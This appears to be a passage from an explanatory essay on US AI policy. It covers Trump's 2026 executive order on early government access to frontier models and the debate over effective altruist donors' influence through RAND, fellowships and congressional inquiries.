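Trump later returned to part of the same problem in an order on AI and cybersecurity, signed on 2 June 2026 and published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyber operations.

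The new order is weaker than Biden's in that developers can refuse to take part, whereas Biden's reporting requirements were compulsory. But it allows stronger scrutiny of those who agree, because government experts can examine the model itself, while Biden's order relied on the companies' own accounts of their tests. In that respect the 2026 framework is closer to the independent assessment that Alstott wanted.

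The new order still gives officials no formal power to block a release. The law firm WilmerHale, in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, concluded that the order imposes no licensing, mandatory safety testing or government veto. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit. This is narrower than a ban, because Congress or an agency with other legal authority could still create a licensing system. The administration has also intervened in other ways. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

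The threshold of 10^26 operations that RAND and Biden's order had in common is outdated. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Developers now get far more out of each operation than they could in 2023, so a threshold meant for models larger than any that existed then would miss many that are much more capable than those models. Biden's order allowed the Commerce Department to update the number. Trump's order avoids the problem by selecting models according to what they can do in tests, regardless of how much computing power was used to train them.

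## The argument over effective altruist influence on AI policy

RAND's work on Executive Order 14110 became a standard example in a wider argument about effective altruism in Washington. Critics say that a few rich donors pay people who share their fears about AI, and that these people then get jobs where officials write policy. They say the resulting policy neglects the harm AI already does, or helps AI companies tied to the donors, and that the public can't see this influence. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, since some could be true and others false.

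The critics also want different things. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on bias in AI, wants more attention to the harms of existing systems. *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (Gebru, 2022) complained that the movement was driving AI research and setting off a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. Ted Cruz objects to regulation itself. In a July 2024 letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, he called "algorithmic discrimination" an "alarmist phrase", while critics like Gebru want the government to tackle it. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) complains that the movement is too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI.

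### Donors and the people they fund

Few people dispute that the money comes from a small group. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. She traced much of their funding to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the convicted cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried. She put their combined giving at more than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest source. That total covers efforts to study the risk as well as to reduce it, so it does not measure spending on political influence.

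Weiss-Blatt calls the result a "top down" movement. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that it was "more fragmented and less sinister". Both could be right, because organisations can depend on the same donor without taking instructions from them or coordinating with one another.

A donor controls a grantee if the donor can change what the grantee concludes, for instance by approving drafts or threatening to withdraw money. A donor has a different kind of influence when it looks for people whose views it likes and pays them to do more of their existing work. Suppose that ten experts on AI policy are equally able, and that five worry mainly about catastrophe and five about discrimination. A donor pays the five who worry about catastrophe to work on policy full time. None of the experts has changed an opinion or softened a finding, but an official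 who needs draft text quickly will probably get it from someone the donor supports.

The public evidence on RAND fits this second kind of influence better than control. Jason Matheny was working on some of the same problems long before Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts. In a talk to effective altruists, Matheny (2017) described a programme at IARPA, the intelligence research agency he then directed, to improve screening of the DNA sequences that customers order from synthesisers. Its manager had a government budget of more than $50 million. Biden's order addressed the same problem six years later.

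RAND can't answer this concern just by saying that its researchers reach their own conclusions. They may well do so, but the donor may still have changed which conclusions officials hear most often. The Washington Examiner noted that some people think such funding gives wealthy donors' preferences more weight in policy discussions.

The same process can start long before a think tank receives a grant. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines how effective altruism and ideas about existential risk helped form a research community through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. These activities affect who enters the field and which questions newcomers think are important. When an agency looks for an AI safety expert, the movement may already have helped train many of the candidates.

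### Jobs in government

Matheny's 2017 talk is the best evidence that he wanted effective altruists in government. He said even junior posts could have "incredible influence", and that the movement was "nowhere near the saturation point" in filling them. He recommended the White House science office and the National Security Council, where he later worked, and said contractors and think tanks could influence government from outside.

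His reasoning was a calculation of expected value, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability:

10 per cent × $10 billion = $1 billion.

A junior official with a one-in-ten chance of affecting a $10 billion decision would therefore affect $1 billion in spending on average. If the official's advice made that spending only slightly better, the benefit would be much smaller than $1 billion.

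Fox News used the talk against Matheny in 2025. An unnamed former Defense Department official said Matheny had since acted on all his calls to "infiltrate" think tanks, government and contractors with a "doomsayer philosophy". A RAND spokesperson replied that Matheny believed sound policy requires a wide range of views and wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service.

Matheny gave his advice openly, and an effective altruist website published the transcript, so there is little sign in the talk of the concealment that the former official's word "infiltrate" suggests. He mostly discussed research budgets, and his examples included global health and animal welfare as well as catastrophic risks. He also pointed out that the conservative Heritage Foundation had substantial influence on the Trump administration of the time. But he was recruiting effective altruists for these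 jobs and asked interested listeners to contact him, which suggests that they did not end up there merely by accident.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service formalised this kind of recruitment. It trains people in technology policy and places them in government offices and think tanks, including RAND. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) reported that Open Philanthropy supplied Horizon's first $2.9 million and that Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon had placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, the White House and two federal departments.

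One Republican host, Senator Jim Banks, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether its fellow had helped. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows had a conflict of interest if they worked on policies in which their funders had a stake. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that host offices direct the fellows' work. A person close to the institute said some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and some have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments. The Examiner showed that fellows had the opportunity to influence policy, but did not show that donors had told any of them how to use it.

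The White House documents that the Washington Examiner published in April 2026 have a similar limit. They show that Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, to bring Ben Buchanan into the Biden White House. Buchanan came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded and which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan later helped design controls on exporting advanced chips to China, a policy Anthropic subsequently urged Trump to keep.

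Georgetown University continued to pay Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his White House work, so his case is a poor example of donors paying officials. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had also used the act to hire AI experts. The documents do show that Buchanan was hired from within a small professional circle. Matheny knew him, and the same donor had funded much of the institution they both came from.

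Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat that officials had worked on AI long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles", and that anyone who thought officials were "somehow being duped" by outsiders was wrong. Beall's company, Gladstone AI, had taken no philanthropic money, which gave him some independence from the donors. But it sold AI testing and training to the government, so he had a business interest in officials taking the risks seriously.

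### Present harms

Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, worried that concern about extinction would overshadow other problems. He told VentureBeat that if the end of the world is a realistic possibility, every other risk logically looks insignificant. He wanted developers to test how ordinary use of AI affects social behaviour and children, and said he had seen "very little of that from the EA movement".

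The claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms depends on several causal steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes one version, in which such talk increases hype and investment in AI, which then draws attention from the harm AI is already doing. The paper argues that the success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk, and that even if the talk did bring in more investment, people would not necessarily have stopped dealing with current harms. It accepts that technology executives can cause a distraction when they resist regulation and promote self-regulation, but questions whether talk of existential risk is what makes them prominent.

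*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Hoes and Gilardi, who found that stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophes without making them less concerned about current harms. This counts against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry. Government offices have limited staff, however, so officials who care equally about biological weapons and biased hiring software may still have time to write only one rule in a year. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

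Biden's order addressed civil rights and employment, but its main binding requirement for AI developers applied only to the most powerful models. Someone concerned mainly with discrimination could reasonably complain that the order treated catastrophic risk more forcefully, though this would not show that RAND or its funder was responsible.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) criticize the focus on existential risk but say they take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. They argue that extreme ideas such as superintelligence lead to weak analysis and distract from the question of who is accountable for AI.

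RAND's recent work has elements of both sides' concerns. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) reported on 26 policy games in which participants responded to severe economic disruption from AI. Many critics want more study of subjects like jobs and economic stability. But the games belong to a series about the aftermath of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), and AlgorithmWatch's paper argues against organising policy around that idea.

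### Money in AI companies

The charge that safety policy serves particular companies rests partly on personal and financial ties. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Matheny was an Anthropic trustee when Biden signed the order. In 2025, according to the Washington Examiner, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer stands to profit personally from the stake, but the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic prospers while it holds the shares.

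*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains how such interests could affect regulation. Policymakers who know little about a new technology ask experts for help, and the best-informed experts often work for companies that the rules will affect. Cruz made a similar argument about Biden's order, telling Matheny that it would "protect powerful and established AI companies". Established firms can benefit from regulation if they can afford lawyers and compliance staff that smaller competitors can't.

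That reasoning does not fit the reporting requirements well. No known model in 2023 reached the general threshold, so the richest developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, would have been the first required to report, while most start-ups had nothing to report. Cruz would have had a better case against a licensing system that covered smaller models, but the order did not create one.

Two of Anthropic's competitors also spoke to VentureBeat. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, did not think large language models posed an existential threat, and Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of AI21 Labs, doubted that model weights were the key to misuse. Yet both companies kept their weights secret for business reasons, so a company could support securing weights without sharing any effective altruist belief. Shoham, speaking as an outsider, saw in the movement both "thoughtful attention" to responsible use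 and "less grounded fear-mongering". Frosst was harsher, and said a worldview that morally justifies "the massive accumulation of personal wealth" deserves suspicion. Bremmer thought it wrong to assume that the push to secure weights was only a cynical business calculation.

AI companies also try to influence policy directly, usually in the opposite direction from RAND's proposals. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* (2026) describes an analysis of 100 news stories about four major AI policy events between 2023 and 2025. The researchers found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate capture, in which public bodies come to serve companies' interests. The main arguments were that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape. This count of incidents in news coverage can't show whether companies or effective altruist donors had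 more influence.

The industry also has an electoral operation. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* compared the plans of Leading the Future, a pro-industry political group, with those of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency group that Republicans thanked for helping to defeat Democrats. Effective altruist donors face organised and well-connected opponents, so it is hard to believe that they dominate AI policy, even if they were unusually influential on one order.

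Cruz feared too much regulation, whereas Williams's complaint implies there will be too little. If people in the movement work for AI companies or own shares in them, they may be reluctant to support a halt that would make those companies worth less. Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI* (2026) summarised a *Financial Times* article that credited the movement's revival to well-placed AI investments, which makes Williams's concern stronger now than it was in 2023.

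### What outsiders could see

Much of the information about RAND was public in 2023 but scattered. In VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* (2023), the reporter admitted that she had recently written about a RAND report on protecting model weights without knowing that all five of its authors had strong effective altruist connections, or that Open Philanthropy had helped to pay for it. She later found much of this through an internet search and the movement's forum.

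Outsiders had no similar way to learn about the drafting. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" both new export controls and an important executive action that he expected the White House to take a week later. The remark fits Cruz's statement that Matheny acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, and it means RAND staff heard about this work roughly seven weeks before Politico's readers did. But "informed" is vague and doesn't establish that RAND wrote any of the final text.

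Borrowed staff can be hard to trace too. *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* (2024), the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement of Cruz's July 2024 inquiry into officials paid from outside the government, points out that agencies do not have to report assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to the government's personnel office. This is a fair complaint whatever one thinks of AI regulation. Secrecy about who helps write policy makes it difficult to catch improper influence and equally difficult for an innocent adviser to disprove an accusation.

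### Two letters from Congress

On 14 December 2023, just before Politico's article appeared, the leaders of the House Science Committee sent the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a letter raising concerns about how its new AI Safety Institute would award research money. The chairman, Frank Lucas, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, signed it together with the leading Republican and Democrat on each of two subcommittees.

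*Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, quotes the central criticism, made in a letter to NIST, that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and had not improved in response to criticism from subject experts. The letter's main text does not name RAND, but a footnote on weak peer review cites a RAND study of AI and biological attacks. The committee members asked NIST for a briefing and told it to hold safety researchers to the same standards as other recipients of federal research funds.

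This criticism is more modest than the charge of undue influence, and more useful, because NIST could act on it without judging anyone's motives. It also identifies a real weakness. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which escaped some of academia's burdens but may have lost some of its strengths. Outside review is especially valuable when one donor funds many of the people who would otherwise review one another's work.

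Cruz's letter to Matheny was far more partisan. He sent it on 13 September 2024, less than eight weeks before the presidential election, and repeatedly called the Democratic candidate, Vice President Kamala Harris, the "AI Czar". As the senior Republican on a committee that Democrats controlled, he could ask questions and attract publicity, but he couldn't compel RAND to answer.

Much of the letter in the Senate Commerce Committee's files concerns censorship. Cruz described Biden's order as a plan to control speech and cited two Homeland Security contracts under which RAND had studied false and misleading information. He also criticised a RAND paper that discussed content moderation rules for generative AI. Congress can legitimately ask about RAND's misinformation work for the government, but these examples don't show that the reporting requirements, which focused on dangers such as biological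 weapons, were a censorship measure.

Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) lists five demands Cruz made of RAND, including an account of its role and information about its personnel, government funding and meetings. He set a deadline of 27 September. RAND does not appear to have answered publicly, though it may have replied privately.

Cruz's later inquiries suggest that effective altruism was only part of what bothered him. In late 2024 he asked the Justice Department about foreign influence on AI policy, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). After becoming chairman, he investigated the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, over its support for Biden's order, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer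 Funds*. The targets of both inquiries were connected to AI regulation that Cruz opposed.

### The Trump administration's attacks

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, took the accusation much further in November 2025, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had used $1 billion to manufacture public distrust of AI. He cited as evidence a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States.

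The poll can't support that conclusion because the two countries also differ in their media, politics and experience of technology, and Sacks couldn't separate these differences from the effect of donations. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that AI had enormous potential but also posed "unprecedented risks", a view that leaders across the political spectrum shared. Adelstein replied that ordinary people mostly feared cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers billionaires worried about.

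That reply is less convincing now. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported that, by September 2026, a *Politico* poll had found that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The Defense Department had just posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its research chief, Emil Michael, had called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Nolan and Forlini reported that opponents of regulation were using such attacks to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation.

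The following month, Wang (2026) alleged in the *Stanford Review* article *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* that there was a premeditated campaign for a government-mandated slowdown, run through political committees, charities and research groups. Such a campaign would differ from what Politico reported about RAND in 2023, when RAND helped with the text of an order that officials were already preparing.

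Meanwhile, the Trump administration had moved towards some of the policies it once blamed on its opponents. Goldman (2026) reported in May, in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, that the team was close to adopting many of the same measures. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described plans that included a formal government review of new models. Effective altruists are unlikely to have captured an administration so hostile to them, so officials can evidently arrive at similar policies for their own reasons, including worries about national security.
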